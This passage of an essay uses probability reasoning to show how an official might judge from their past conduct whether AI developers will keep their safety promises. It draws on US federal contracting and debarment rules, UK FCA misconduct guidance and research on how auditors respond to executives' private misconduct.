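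A bad impression can also spread to unrelated matters. This is the reverse of the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of someone's other qualities. *‘If Immoral Then Unable’*, which describes four experiments with 1,418 people, found that immoral behaviour lowered people's opinion of someone's ability more than incompetence lowered their opinion of someone's morals. An official who is disgusted by a developer's exit contracts may start to doubt its safety tests too. She needs a separate ratio for the claim that its engineers would miss a dangerous result, and for an exit contract that ratio is probably close to 1.

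### Who is talking, and who is watching

So far the official has known what happened. More often she has only an accusation, from someone who may want the company to fail. Suppose 40% of breakers and 10% of keepers have misled their boards, so that proof of it would have a ratio of 4. A rival makes the accusation in 90% of cases where it is true and 30% of cases where it is false. Out of 100 companies of each kind, the rival will accuse 54 breakers (36 rightly and 18 wrongly) and 36 keepers (9 rightly and 27 wrongly). The accusation therefore has a ratio of only 1.5. It lowers a 50% chance that the company will keep its promises to 40%, while proof would lower it to 20%. If a careful investigator also makes the accusation in 90% of true cases but in only 1% of false ones, her accusation lowers the chance to 21%.

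Critics can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a company has had 20 dealings, each with a 10% chance of having gone badly if the company is a breaker and a 5% chance if it is a keeper. If the official picks one dealing at random and finds misconduct, the ratio is 2. But a critic who examines all 20 will find at least one bad case at 88% of breakers and 64% of keepers, so the ratio for learning that the critic found something is less than 1.4. This is why it matters that *The OpenAI Files* and Samin's post don't list the promises the companies kept. Readers can judge a company much better when a critic reports how many dealings he examined and how many were fine.

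Good conduct is weaker evidence when a company knows that someone is watching, as companies often do. Gilbert and Malone, in *Correspondence Bias*, examine people's tendency to attribute behaviour to character when circumstances would explain it. With an inspector present, perhaps 95% of companies that would keep their AI safety promises and 90% of those that would break them will follow the rules. Seeing a company follow the rules then raises the probability that it will keep its promises from 50% to only 51%. If nobody is watching and 90% of the first group and 45% of the second follow the rules, the same behaviour raises the probability to 67%, but an official assessing the company will seldom find out about it.

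She may not always need to. If an inspector will also be present when the safety promise falls due, 90% of breakers might behave then too, and she can base her forecast on the inspector's presence.

### Officials who already judge by past conduct

American officials who buy for the government must by law consider a company's character. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, requires a bidder to have "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The contracting officer must turn down a bidder unless there is a clear indication that it is responsible. Agencies are applying the new text through temporary measures while formal rulemaking continues, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

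US federal contracting rules limit which parts of a bidder's record are relevant, but they don't set how much a bad record should count. For larger contracts, contracting officers must check a database that covers five years of the bidder's record. The *FAR Overhaul* warns that some of this information might be irrelevant, such as an expired sanction or a contract for "completely different products or services".

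The government can also debar a company, which excludes it from new contracts for a time. The official who decides should consider, among other things, how senior the wrongdoers were, whether the company's leaders tolerated the offence, whether there was a pattern, and whether the company reported the problem promptly. These are largely the same features that make an incident informative. Yet debarment covers every division unless the decision limits it, which makes sense only if the fault is company-wide or the purpose is partly to pressure the leaders. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended all of BP's main American business from new contracts over the Deepwater Horizon spill, citing a "lack of business integrity". It lifted the suspension in 2014.

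It is hard to tell how well any of this predicts performance. A company the government rejects never gets to perform the contract, so nobody can count how many rejections were mistakes.

British finance applies a similar test to individuals. Firms must check that senior staff are "fit and proper", and new guidance on misconduct outside work took effect on 1 September 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, says in *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025) that dishonesty in private life is always relevant. But it also says that firms should not assume somebody will repeat private misconduct at work, and that a "remote or speculative" risk is not enough. After firms objected, the FCA dropped frequent minor driving offences from its draft guidance as an example of relevant lawbreaking, although Davidson and colleagues had counted even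 speeding tickets in their study of fraudulent executives.

A tribunal had already limited the inference in 2021. The FCA had banned a Mr Frensham from the industry over a conviction that involved no financial fraud or dishonesty and was unrelated to his regulated work. The tribunal decided that the conviction alone did not justify the ban, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Non-Financial Misconduct Reassessed in Light of Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority*. It upheld the ban anyway because he had not been open with the regulator. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal considers Crispin Odey's case* (2026) says that the tribunal separated personal from professional integrity, and that the FCA has since banned two people over convictions for violent crimes.

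The guidance lets the FCA ban someone who is unlikely to reoffend if letting them work would damage public confidence in the industry, so not every such ban reflects a prediction that the person will reoffend. An official who only wants to know whether a developer will keep its promises should leave public confidence out of the estimate.

The FCA expects its new rule and guidance to cost firms £75 million at first and £40 million a year afterwards, and judges that the benefits are greater. In its consultation, 95% of respondents wanted the guidance. This suggests that firms find the guidance useful, but it does not show that the people they exclude would have broken the rules.

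The evidence is better for auditors, who check companies' accounts. *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal* (Christensen, Cline and colleagues, 2024) found that when the press reports private misconduct by a client's executives or directors, auditors charge higher fees that year and are more likely to resign. They react more strongly to dishonesty and sexual misconduct than to violence or substance abuse, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*.

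Companies whose leaders face such allegations tend to have less reliable accounts, and Christensen and colleagues found that the auditors' extra work removed part of the difference. So the inference was useful even though it proved nothing about a particular client. The auditors who stayed treated the allegation as a reason to check more carefully, which does little harm if the client turns out to be honest. The official could likewise ask a developer with a bad record for its test results instead of refusing to deal with it.

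Auditors may be worse at noticing smaller signs of misconduct. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* reports experiments in which financial executives were willing to misreport earnings even under a finance chief who was kind to employees and relaxed about profits. Auditors who assessed the executives' decisions did not react to a gradual slide from minor lapses to false figures.

Christensen and colleagues found that auditors mostly waited for an allegation to become public before responding, and responded less when the client mattered more to their income. The official may share this weakness, because a government that depends on one developer's models will have a similar reason to overlook what it hears about that developer.
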